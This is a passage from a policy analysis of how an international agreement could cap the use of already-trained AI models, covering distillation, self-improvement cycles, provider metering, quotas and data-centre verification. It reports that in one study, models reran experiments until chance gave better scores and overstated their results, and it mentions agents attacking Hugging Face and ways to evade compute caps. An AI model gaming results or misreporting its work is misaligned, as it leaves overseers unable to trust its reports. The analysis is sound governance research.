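Software mattered as much as compute. Martin writes that early attempts at the first proof failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements were still unproved. In later work, more than half of the runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had to be stopped or restarted because the machine ran out of memory or other resources. Giving each agent its own virtual machine and a shared database made 1,000 agents workable. The point at which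 extra compute stops helping therefore depends on the software as well as the weights. A grandfathered model's performance could plateau in its acceptance tests, then rise above that level a year later with better software.

Some work has no obvious plateau. In the project in which 45 agents found 266 security flaws, Anthropic observed that the agents kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate as they used more tokens. The total would have to level off eventually, as the software ran out of flaws.

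Small models can also benefit from more computation per task. Google (2026) says that teams of agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash, from its line of faster and cheaper models, solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science, including Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, with a computer-checked proof. Google does not say how much compute it used to train the model, or whether a single instance could have solved the problems.

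Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* found that teams of agents did much better than single agents in some configurations and worse in others. The successes in mathematics and security all come from work that can be divided into parts and that a program can fully or mostly check.

### Which limit would close the leak

For new models, states could set a lower training cap to account for inference scaling. Suppose they want no model to perform better than one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, and they expect users to spend up to 100 times the usual inference compute per task. If 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute can substitute for one order of magnitude more training compute, the cap should be about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This adjustment can't help with grandfathered models, which have already been trained, so states can only limit how those models are run.

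A limit on total compute would not stop a provider from using a large amount of compute on one task. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example produces 1.3 trillion tokens a day. If a limit cut that by 99%, ordinary users would lose almost all their service, but the provider could still produce the two billion tokens of the second Fermat proof six times a day. The provider might even prefer such work, since customers with very hard problems can pay more per token than people who want help with an email.

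The other aggregate limits fail for the same reason. The Fermat team's 1,000 agents were about 0.3% of the 300,000 instances that the example cluster could run. Aguirre's proposed limit on computing speed, 10²⁰ FLOP/s, would not have prevented the work either. If Fable 5.2 were the size of the example model, writing the proof would have taken about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 1/25,000 of that limit.

Only a cap on compute per task addresses the leak directly. The natural level for that cap is the largest budget at which inspectors tested the model before accepting it. If they tested it with 50 million tokens per task, nobody could use more until inspectors had tested it at a higher budget. Caparelli Piochi proposes something similar for the EU, where providers would declare the largest reasoning budget per call and regulators would test models at that budget. For agents, though, the limit should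 cover the whole task, because one task can involve hundreds of calls.

Such a cap would restrict the most ambitious work. A limit of 50 million tokens would have ruled out both Fermat proofs, and by AISI's figures it would rule out most jobs that take a person a week. States could license larger projects individually, and there might be few enough to review.

Evasion by splitting up tasks is harder to prevent. The agents in McFadyen and colleagues' study regularly replaced their history with a summary and carried on. A user could save the same kind of summary and the agent's files, then open a new task with them. A cap might therefore fail to restrain long projects, even though the study found that several short attempts worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks where the agent has to build on its earlier work. To enforce the cap, a provider would have to recognise that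 separate sessions, perhaps from separate accounts, belonged to one project.

States could also reduce the need for a cap by testing models with much larger token budgets before accepting them. If a model showed no unacceptable ability with two billion tokens per task, there would be little reason to stop people from using 50 million. Running AISI's 71 hacking tasks five times each at $80,000 per attempt would cost about $28 million, which governments could afford for a handful of grandfathered models. They would have to repeat at least some of the tests as software for organising agents improved.

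## Whether a grandfathered model's output can be used to build stronger models

Extra computation at run time normally helps only with the task at hand, but a developer can save the resulting answers and train another model on them. Through this process, called distillation, the new model can learn to give similar answers without the extra computation. A developer can also repeat the process, so that each new model generates training data for the next, or use a model to research better training methods. In all these cases, much of the computation that makes AI more capable is inference, which a training cap may not count.

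### Distillation into a smaller model

A distilled model, or student, is usually weaker than its teacher but much better than it would have been without distillation. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported training a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. The student scored 72.6% on a set of contest mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same small model, the model scored only 47%.

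Generating a dataset of this size takes little compute. If the average example has 10,000 tokens, which is probably an overestimate, the whole set comes to 8 billion tokens. The earlier example service, with 10,000 chips and 100 billion active parameters, could generate that in nine minutes. Training the student on the set three times would take less than 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI's draft requires developers to report training runs only above 10²² FLOP, so inspectors might never hear of the project. A limit on output volume low enough to prevent distillation on this scale would also end ordinary service.

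DeepSeek's student model had already been through extensive pre-training, so it mainly had to learn how to reason. Passing on a teacher's broad knowledge takes far more data, and a small student may not be able to absorb that knowledge. Ruiloba Portilla cites a finding that models below a certain size can't learn rare and complex tasks from any amount of data, because common tasks use up their capacity.

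Suppose a developer wants 10¹² tokens, about a fifteenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. At 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, generating them takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The example service could do this in 18.5 hours, assuming a moderately sized model and modern serving software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses Meta's figure of about 1,000 tokens per second for Llama on 16 chips. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need 18.5 days. A volume limit would have to cut the example service's output by 99.8% to stretch the job to a year, assuming the provider used all the remaining output for training data.

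Distillation can also weaken the deployment limit. A student with 10 billion active parameters needs a tenth as much computation per token as a teacher with 100 billion, so a limit in FLOP/s would allow ten times as many tokens. If the limit named only the grandfathered model, the student would be exempt. An agreement should therefore also apply the limit to models distilled from a grandfathered model, at least when they come close to its performance.

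### Repeated cycles of reasoning and training

Ord describes how a developer could use an existing model to build a stronger one through what he calls iterated distillation and amplification. The developer boosts the model's performance with extra inference compute, trains a new model to match that performance without the extra compute, and then repeats both steps with the new model.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. In each cycle, two copies of the current network played 25,000 games against each other, using search to look many moves ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to pick the moves the search had picked and to predict who would win. The retrained network played slightly worse than the old network with search but better than the old network alone, and adding search to it raised the level of play again. After 36 hours, the program was better than the version that had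 beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, which Ord calculates is about 1,160 cycles.

Go has rules that settle who has won, so the program never trained on a wrong result. Mathematics and programming come close, because software can check a proof or run a program. For essays, Ord suggests that a developer could use extra compute to write many drafts, edit them intensively and keep the best. But if the model judging the drafts favors bad writing, its successor will learn the same preference.

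Ord is unsure whether the process would work for language models. It might plateau quickly, need a larger model at each step or take years of engineering. He wrote in October 2025 that the lack of a known success "should give pause". He also mentions reports that OpenAI trained its o3 model on data from many runs of o1, which would be one round of the cycle. Ruiloba Portilla found in August 2026 that the preconditions are in place. Developers have been roughly halving model size relative to training compute every 15 months, which makes models cheaper to run and therefore to generate data with. But public data can't show whether any company is repeating the cycle.

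A rough calculation suggests that generating training data might take far more computation than training on it. Suppose the provider of the example model wants 10¹¹ tokens of excellent answers and makes 100 attempts at each, keeping only the best. Generating the required 10¹³ tokens takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about eight days on the example service. Training the model on the selected answers takes only 6 × 10²² FLOP, or under six hours on the same chips, so generating the data accounts for 97% of the computation.

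Using all its capacity, the provider could complete more than 40 such cycles a year, so a volume limit that allowed only one would have to cut the service by 98%. Stopping simple distillation would require an even larger cut, but this one would still deprive nearly all customers of the model.

### Which computation counts as training

Whether an agreement lets a grandfathered model's output be used to build stronger models depends on which computation it counts as training. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, any training of a model that existed before the agreement is post-training, and no post-training run may exceed 10²³ FLOP. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. Its definitions don't mention data that a provider generates before a run, perhaps as part of its ordinary service, and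 later uses for training. *Article II*, the web version of the definitions published by If Anyone Builds It, lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, but doesn't add the compute used for it to the run's total.

Aguirre's accounting rule, in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, is much broader. Under it, a fine-tuned model's training compute includes the compute used to prepare its data, and a distilled model's includes the compute used to train its teacher. The table applies three ways of counting to the cycle above and assumes that the original model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5.

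| What counts | Compute counted after one cycle | Compared with MIRI's post-training limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the selected answers | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 60% of the limit |
| Generating the answers as well | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 21 times the limit |
| The original model's training as well (Aguirre) | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,000 times the limit |

Combined with a low cap, Aguirre's rule would ban all distillation from grandfathered models, however small the student. It might also ban training a new model on web pages that Claude wrote. Aguirre traces computation back to the last significant human change, so Claude's training compute would count toward the new model's total. Developers would have to remove almost all AI-written text from their data, and nobody can do that reliably. Under Aguirre's own cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, however, the rule would do little to stop repeated cycles, because the original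 training would count only once, leaving room for about 340 cycles.

Counting the compute used to generate the data, but not the teacher's original training, suits repeated cycles better, because the extra attempts that make the answers good would also push the total over the limit. Ord says the EU's AI Act already works this way, counting inference during training towards its threshold. An agreement would also have to add up successive runs on the same model. MIRI's limit, as worded, applies to each run separately, so a developer could repeat the cycle indefinitely while staying below the limit each time.

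A student trained from scratch raises a further problem, because it is a new model and falls under the draft's higher cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Above 10²² FLOP, however, developers have to show inspectors all their training data and may use only techniques on an approved list. The agreement's technical body could prohibit training on a grandfathered model's output by leaving it off that list. The list doesn't apply to small projects like DeepSeek's, so only a rule on use would help there, such as a ban on training other models on a grandfathered model's output without a licence. Such a rule would be hard to enforce against small developers, but it would apply regardless of the amount of data.

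Physical limits on data centres would not close this gap. MIRI's draft would let inspectors slow the links between chips so that the chips can run models but can't train large ones. This works because training requires groups of chips to exchange updates to all of a model's weights, while inference sends only text in and out. Scher and Thiergart calculate that ordinary training of Llama needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth between groups of 128 chips as inference does. They give 1 megabit per second for each group as an illustrative limit.

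They warn that such limits would not prevent the generation of synthetic data, and so might not slow development much if generating it became the main cost of training. It is already the main cost in the cycle above. At the 17 bits per token they assume, 10¹² tokens take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The example service's 78 groups of chips could send that much text in two and a half days over links of 1 megabit per second each, or sooner if they compressed it. The developer could then train on it wherever the agreement allows training.

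### The model as a researcher

A grandfathered model could also help to build stronger models without writing their training data. If it found a more efficient training method, every developer could use that method to build a better model under the same cap. If models doing AI research doubled the pace of progress, the computation needed for a given capability would fall ninefold each year, instead of the threefold that MIRI cites. After two years, a training run at the cap would match one using 81 times as much computation with today's methods, instead of 9 times.

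Recent tests give very different impressions of how well models do this work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a model's judgement in designing experiments separately from its ability to write code. It used eight problems from AI development, such as selecting pre-training data or fine-tuning a model. The tested model proposed each experiment and interpreted the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one H100. At least two of 24 recruited experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard.

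Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as this standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So most of the recent progress has been in reaching a good result sooner. That still matters under an agreement that restricts computation, because a researcher who needs half as many experiments can do twice as much research with the same chips.

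*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task, in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new post-training technique. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique that human researchers published in 2026 and the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that technique's gain, or 15% after Epoch AI allowed for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

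The published technique was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but both still fell short of its results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks, and that AI is far from automating AI research.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with a clear score and quick feedback, and their models did not have to decide what was worth studying, whereas Epoch AI's models had to find an idea themselves. Epoch AI's human standard was also much higher, because a published success is the best of many attempts by many researchers, while each TasteVal problem had only a few experts with 40 hours of computing time. But Epoch AI tested only one innovation and did not test Opus 5.5.

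METR's results show the same divide between measurable tasks and judgement. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly. But models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the work researchers later published. The proposals matched the broad directions of that work, but matched its concrete approaches much less closely. This measure is harsh because it would also count a good idea that no human had as a miss.

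A model doesn't have to work alone to speed up research, though. Earlier in November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks this already crosses the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's own safety policy. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

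These findings are consistent if models do the measurable parts of research very well and people still choose the direction. A company under a training cap would have both the models and the people. It would have less freedom to run large experiments than Anthropic has today, so the acceleration would probably be smaller. Even so, an agreement signed now would grandfather the models in use when METR made its estimate.

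### Limiting the amount of research or banning it

A limit on the quantity of inference would have to be extremely tight to hold back AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers. The example service could run 5,000 instances around the clock with 1.7% of its capacity. Even after a 98% cut, the provider could therefore assign more instances to research than these companies have technical researchers.

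The experiments can also be very small. One TasteVal attempt uses at most 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a seventieth of the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft. A research project could run many of these without any single training run attracting attention. Not every discovery at this scale would carry over to larger models, but developers could test the most promising ones in permitted runs.

A rule on permitted uses targets the problem much better. MIRI's draft already bans research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, and as worded the ban would apply whether people or models do the work. The draft allows research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. But the two kinds of research are hard to tell apart, because an agent that improves the training of a medical model may use the same code and discover the same techniques as one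 that improves a general model.

The draft relies mostly on people to check the ban, through methods such as interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. If models did most of the research, a secret project would need fewer people and so would have fewer potential whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have to verify that existing models aren't doing dangerous research, which Scher and colleagues admit is much harder than verifying that nobody is training a new one. They considered the problem manageable because models in August 2025 didn't clearly seem able to contribute much to such research. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is no longer true.

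## Metering and limiting use through the provider

A ban on certain research and a cap on total use both depend on records of how a model has been used. Providers already keep many of these records, because they bill customers by the token and must keep any one customer from overloading the service. An agreement could use the same meters, as long as the company running them is honest.

### What a provider counts

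The provider sends the customer a usage record with each answer. According to Ansari, Anthropic's record lists new input tokens, tokens written to the cache, tokens read from it, output tokens and tokens used for hidden reasoning. OpenAI, Google and Amazon's Bedrock service keep similar records. A token limit that included hidden reasoning would therefore need no new measuring equipment.

For a limit in FLOP, inspectors would also need to know how many active parameters the model has, which companies often keep secret.

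### Limits for each customer

Providers also restrict how fast each customer can use a model. Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* give these standard limits for two recent models:

| Model and customer tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Start | 4,000 | 500,000 input, 100,000 output |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Build | 10,000 | 1.5 million input, 300,000 output |
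| Claude Fable 5.2, Scale | 13,000 | 4 million input, 800,000 output |
| GPT-6 Astra, Build | 5,000 | 1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, Launch | 10,000 | 4 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, Grow | 15,000 | 40 million |

Anthropic combines these speed limits, which restrain bursts, with a monthly spending cap of $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the tier. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, a customer on the Start tier generating output at the maximum speed would reach the cap in about two hours, and one on the Scale tier in a little over four days. The largest customers negotiate their own limits and have no spending cap.

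Neither restriction greatly limits compute per task. The second Fermat proof used about two billion output tokens. With the restrictions, it would have taken a Scale customer 42 hours instead of 28.7 and used 40% of the monthly cap, not counting the text the agents read.

Both companies also limit how quickly a customer's use can grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens per minute to add no more than 50% every 15 minutes. That protects the servers from a sudden rush, but use could still grow fivefold in an hour. An agreement meant to give society time to adjust would need a similar rule limiting growth over months.

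These rate limits are commercial settings, which companies change when it suits them. Ansari's May 2026 copy of Anthropic's documentation lists a limit of 50 requests per minute for the lowest tier. By December, the lowest standard tier allowed 1,000 or 4,000 requests per minute, depending on the model, although new customers may start with a lower limit.

### From customer limits to a limit on the model

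Customers' individual limits do not add up to a meaningful cap on a model's total use, because together they allow far more than the provider could deliver at once. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums and does not guarantee that the capacity will be available. The earlier example service, with 10,000 chips, handles 900 million tokens per minute. If every customer had the Scale allowance for Fable 5.2, fewer than 200 of them could use all of that capacity.

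The provider could shrink the allowances until their total fitted under the cap. With 10,000 customers, each would get 90,000 tokens per minute, less than a fiftieth of the Scale allowance, and most of that would go unused whenever customers were idle. A shared counter would work better, with each request drawing tokens from a single pool for the whole model. Once the pool was empty, the software would refuse or delay new requests. OpenAI's servers already send one error message when a customer's traffic grows too fast and another when the model as a whole is overloaded. They could also send the second message when the model reached a legal cap, even if the chips had spare capacity.

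The counter would have to cover every way of buying the model. Anthropic sets separate limits for batches of non-urgent requests, for agents it hosts and for its fast mode. A single Grow customer can have 15 billion tokens of batch work waiting for GPT-6 Astra, which would occupy the whole example service for about 17 minutes.

Sales through other companies' clouds make use only somewhat harder to tally. According to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, Anthropic itself manages the limits for the Claude service it sells through Amazon's cloud. Bedrock, which Amazon runs, has its own quotas for each region, so Amazon would have to report Bedrock's use to the same counter. The reports need not be instant, because if every seller reported once a minute, the example service could exceed a daily budget by at most about 0.07%.

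The companies would also have to agree on what to count. Anthropic leaves cached text out of its input limits, so a customer with a limit of 2 million tokens per minute and 80% of its text in the cache can process 10 million. For output, Anthropic counts the tokens the model writes. OpenAI's calculation uses the larger of two numbers: the maximum answer length the customer requested and an estimate based on the length of the request. The same limit in tokens per minute can therefore allow different amounts of work at the two companies.

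Versions of the same model are easier to cover with a single limit. Anthropic already applies one combined limit to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and another to three versions of Claude Mythos. An agreement could likewise set one limit for a grandfathered model, its compressed copies and its permitted updates.

### Why internal use needs its own meter

A company's own staff and agents also run its models, and customer bills don't include this use. An inspector who added up invoices would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and would also miss a model doing research for its own developer.

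Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains why the boundary between internal and external use matters for rules on research. Auditors would have to tell the two apart and check that a model on the public service wasn't doing AI research that was then passed back to the company. The boundary matters less for a cap on total use, since a token counts the same whoever requested it, but the company still has to log both internal and external use.

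Drafters would also have to decide how to treat monitoring. If a company uses a grandfathered model to monitor other agents for misuse, a strict cap would give it a reason to monitor less. A separate allowance for monitoring would avoid this, although auditors would have to check that the company used the allowance for nothing else.

### How ready these tools are

Ansari's taxonomy covers twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor use, seven verify what the monitoring shows, and seven enforce rules. Each is rated from 1 to 4. A 1 means a major provider already has the technical component in commercial use, a 2 means it needs two or three years of integration, a 3 means it needs five to ten years of research, and a 4 means it exists only as an idea. Where the evidence was unclear, Ansari chose the less favourable rating.

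Fifteen mechanisms, including token accounting and rate limiting, got a 1. The mechanisms that aren't ready are mostly forms of cryptographic proof, such as a certificate showing which model produced an answer. An outsider would need these proofs to check a provider's figures without trusting the provider.

A rating of 1 means only that the component exists, so Ansari also rated all twenty mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary. These combine three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the operator who deploys the model, the user, and someone who retrains it. Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources. Against a state-level operator, seventeen are inadequate and three give partial protection: secure hardware that attests to what it runs, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and rate limiting.

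The partial rating for rate limiting looks generous. Ansari argues that even a state has to go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a government that holds a model's weights and owns enough chips can run the model for its own army or ministries without one. Ansari rates token accounting inadequate for much the same reason, because such an operator controls the meter. This case is central to an international agreement, since the parties are states.

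The ratings rest on thin evidence. One person assigned them all, and a second rater checked only seven of the twenty readiness ratings. The two agreed on five and differed by one step on the others, with the second rater less optimistic both times. This gives a weighted kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The unweighted kappa is only 0.53, and Ansari calculates that changing a single rating would move the weighted one by about 0.13. Nobody re-rated the table of adversaries, which matters more for an agreement to limit use. Ansari also searched the companies' documentation by keyword instead of reading it in full. The finding that token meters and rate limits are in commercial use is reliable, because anyone can look up the published limits, but the finer distinctions are one informed person's judgement.

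### Disclosing what a company's chips do

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for extending these records to a whole company. Dean and Larsen want to slow the arrival of more capable AI by moving chips away from capabilities research, and they need a way to prove that a company has moved them.

The company begins by logging every job on its chips and measuring its use in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour). For a customer's request, the log records the account, chip type, time, model and number of tokens, and whether the company later trains on the exchange. For internal inference, it also links to any research jobs the model started. For a research job, it lists the owner, code and datasets.

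Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. Any job that improves capabilities counts, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen admit that this category is hard to define precisely. The company also estimates how much of its hardware sat idle, for instance because new racks were not yet running.

To add up hours on different chips, the company converts them into H100-equivalents or a similar unit. The ratio it chooses can change the result a lot. Suppose a company does research on 10,000 H100s and serves customers on 10,000 newer chips. If each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, customers get 71% of the compute. If it counts as 10, they get 91%, even though the chips and their uses are the same. The company could defend either ratio, because the newer chips' advantage in serving models is much larger than their peak speed suggests.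 Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios they use.

The company then publishes its allocation, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that class really went to capabilities work, the sample would include some of that work 96% of the time, or 45% of the time if the share were 2%. An auditor would still have to recognise the work from its description.

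Finally, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would first include the reports in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later in a channel that carries serious liability, such as financial reporting. They think executives who could be punished for a false report would check their own company more carefully.

Dean and Larsen say that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to classify work favourably and some computation might never enter the log. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to mislead the auditor. The scheme is still unproven, and they write in the accompanying blog post that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

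Even a 6% error could be large compared with a tight quota. If the 6% is a share of a company's total compute, a company with 200,000 H100-equivalents would have an uncertainty of 12,000, more than the whole example service uses. The same error would be tolerable for a cap on a widely used model.

The same log could support a deployment limit. An auditor would only have to establish which model a job ran, which would be easier than establishing whether the job advanced AI because the question is more definite. Adding up the tokens or GPU-hours logged under a grandfathered model's name would give its total use.

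The proposal, however, is meant to do almost the opposite of limiting deployment. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% of a company's compute, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Customers would get 2.7 times as much compute from the same hardware. The think tank IFP likewise suggests moving compute towards inference and new applications if automated AI research becomes too risky.

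Any deployment limit frees chips, and if a company may use them for research, limiting customers could speed up the development of stronger models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models moving compute from customers to safety research instead, mostly early on. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one version of the model and from 25% to 14% in another. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so a government can't use the results to estimate how large the benefit would be. But they suggest that a limit on customers could be more useful if the agreement also specified how the freed chips are used.

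### Who may use a model and how much

Companies and governments have more experience with restricting who may use a model than with restricting its total use. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with alarming hacking abilities, only to selected companies and organisations so they could strengthen their defences, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Decoder reports that around 50 had access.

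A short list of users can account for a large amount of use. Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations to the list of approved Mythos users, for a total of about 120. If each had the Scale allowance for Fable 5.2, together they could use 64% of the example service. A provider could also open a model to everyone and still keep its total use low. The worry about Mythos was that some users might do harm with it, which a list of approved users addresses but a cap on total use would not.

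The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to its Mythos model, according to press reports that relied on unnamed sources. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that officials objected on security grounds and also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more companies without hindering the government's own use. *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied the second point, telling Axios that "Compute is not a constraint". The episode is therefore weak evidence that a government has limited the scale of a model's use. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), but this too was a decision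 about who could use the models rather than how much they could be used.

### Dividing a scarce quota

If a cap left less capacity than people wanted, the provider could ration it by raising its price until demand fell to the permitted level. OpenAI already prices requests by urgency, charging half the standard rate for GPT-6 Astra when a customer can wait and double for fast mode. Under a cap on computing speed, discounts for waiting would move work into quiet hours and let more people use the model. They would not help under a monthly token budget, because a token counts the same against the budget at any hour.

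If governments sold the quota instead, a regulator could auction the example service's daily output in 1,300 lots of a billion tokens each, with every winner paying the lowest accepted bid. The regulator would need to limit how much one buyer could hold, or a rich company could buy most of the supply to keep it from competitors.

Dividing the example service's output equally among a billion people sounds fairer but would give each person only 1,300 tokens a day, enough for a short chat or about an eighth of a 10,000-token task. Letting people sell their shares would help those with little money but bring back most of the inequality in use.

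Giving priority to valuable uses requires someone to judge what each request is for. It would be easier to reserve capacity for particular institutions, such as public hospitals and universities, and auction the rest. The institutions might use some of their share badly, but an official can check that they qualify without reading their prompts.

The method of division also affects how much people gain from opening several accounts. OpenAI applies its limits to organisations and projects instead of individual users, and a single organisation may be an app with millions of users. Equal shares would give each additional identity another share. Extra accounts bring no advantage in an auction without a ceiling, because buyers still pay for every token, but a ceiling gives a large buyer some reason to bid under several names.

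Splitting use across several accounts would not raise the model's total use if all accounts drew on one pool. It does weaken limits on a single customer or task, so those limits would require identity checks. Ansari compares this to banking, where firms have to know their customers and report suspicious activity. Providers already verify some accounts, but Ansari distinguishes this from the full checks that banks perform.

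### What the logs reveal

Enforcing a token quota requires very little private information. The provider has to know how many tokens each account used, and an international inspector may need only the total. Rules about what the model is used for are far more intrusive, because enforcing a ban on AI research, for example, can require a person or program to read users' requests. Ansari thinks that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to intercepting communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unclear whether existing privacy laws would permit monitoring as detailed as enforcement requires.

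Companies already store some of this material. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default. Google keeps its own for 90 days, or 60 for a group of models that includes Claude Mythos and Fable. Some business customers can get zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. Dean and Larsen's log would also leave out prompts and answers but keep the token counts. Even counts can be sensitive, since a competitor or a foreign government might infer an urgent project from a sudden rise in a company's use at night.

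One of the few numerical caps on inference in any proposal also concerns privacy. According to a critical review of Plan A on LessWrong, the AI Futures Project would allow only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to run consumer inference with zero data retention, enough for 3 million simultaneous conversations at 30 instances per chip. A further 100 million H100-equivalents could run with a weaker, probabilistic privacy guarantee, and up to 100 billion with none. The reviewer fears that governments could read almost everything people do with AI, and that they could easily drop the privacy guarantees while keeping the monitoring. A co-author of the plan replied that it would still work with a much larger private share.

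A deployment limit could avoid most of this danger if inspectors received only totals. They would then need another way to check whether the provider had counted everything.

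## Verifying and enforcing a limit in declared data centres

An inspector who doesn't trust a provider's totals has to find out which model is running, on how many chips and for how long, and whether the provider is hiding other work among the declared jobs. Baker and colleagues divide this into two tasks, checking first that the provider's declarations are true and then that they are complete.

Total computation is easier to bound than instances or tokens, because inspectors can count chips and no chip can exceed its peak speed. Instances and tokens exist only in software, so an inspector looking at a server rack can't tell whether it is running 20 long conversations or 200 short ones without the provider's own logs.

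### A fixed set of chips

The simplest design would allow the model to run only on a fixed set of chips that inspectors have counted and keep under watch. The ceiling on its use is then

maximum computation = number of chips × peak speed × time

For the earlier example of 10,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, this gives 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP per day. At 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the model could process at most 4.3 trillion tokens a day, regardless of the provider's records.

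This ceiling is loose, because at 30% utilisation the chips process only 1.3 trillion tokens. A cautious inspector would also have to base the ceiling on each chip's peak speed in its fastest number format, and 8-bit arithmetic doubles the ceiling on an H100. Negotiators could instead choose the number of chips based on their expected output and accept that better software will raise that output.

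Other work hidden on the same chips doesn't threaten the limit, since it uses capacity that the model could have used. But that work could include training that breaks the training cap, so inspectors would still have to look for it.

Making sure that the model runs nowhere else is much harder. A large provider has many other declared chips and probably has backup copies of the weights. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a model, and suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and watching that data centre closely. This works best against thieves, but a provider that wants to cheat can load a backup onto its other chips, so inspectors also have to check what those chips are doing.

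The design would also reduce the provider's flexibility. Providers like to run a model on whichever chips are free or closest to its users. With a fixed set, a provider would have to either buy enough chips for the busiest hour and have spare capacity at night, or buy enough for average demand and turn users away in the evening. A power failure at the site could take the model offline everywhere. Inspectors would also have to supervise the replacement of every broken chip.

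Baker and colleagues discuss two ideas that are close to this design. One is a cap on the computing power that a company or state may own, which inspectors could verify without looking at how anyone uses the chips. The other, from earlier work by Kulp and colleagues, locks chips into "fixed sets" that are impractical for training. Reserving a set for one model is harder to verify than an ownership cap because it adds a rule about which weights may run where. Counting the chips needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if states let them in.

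### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for the provider's other chips. They designed each layer to be able to verify compliance on its own if fully developed. The table applies the layers to a deployment limit.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Which model each chip ran | Current chips may be easy to hack |
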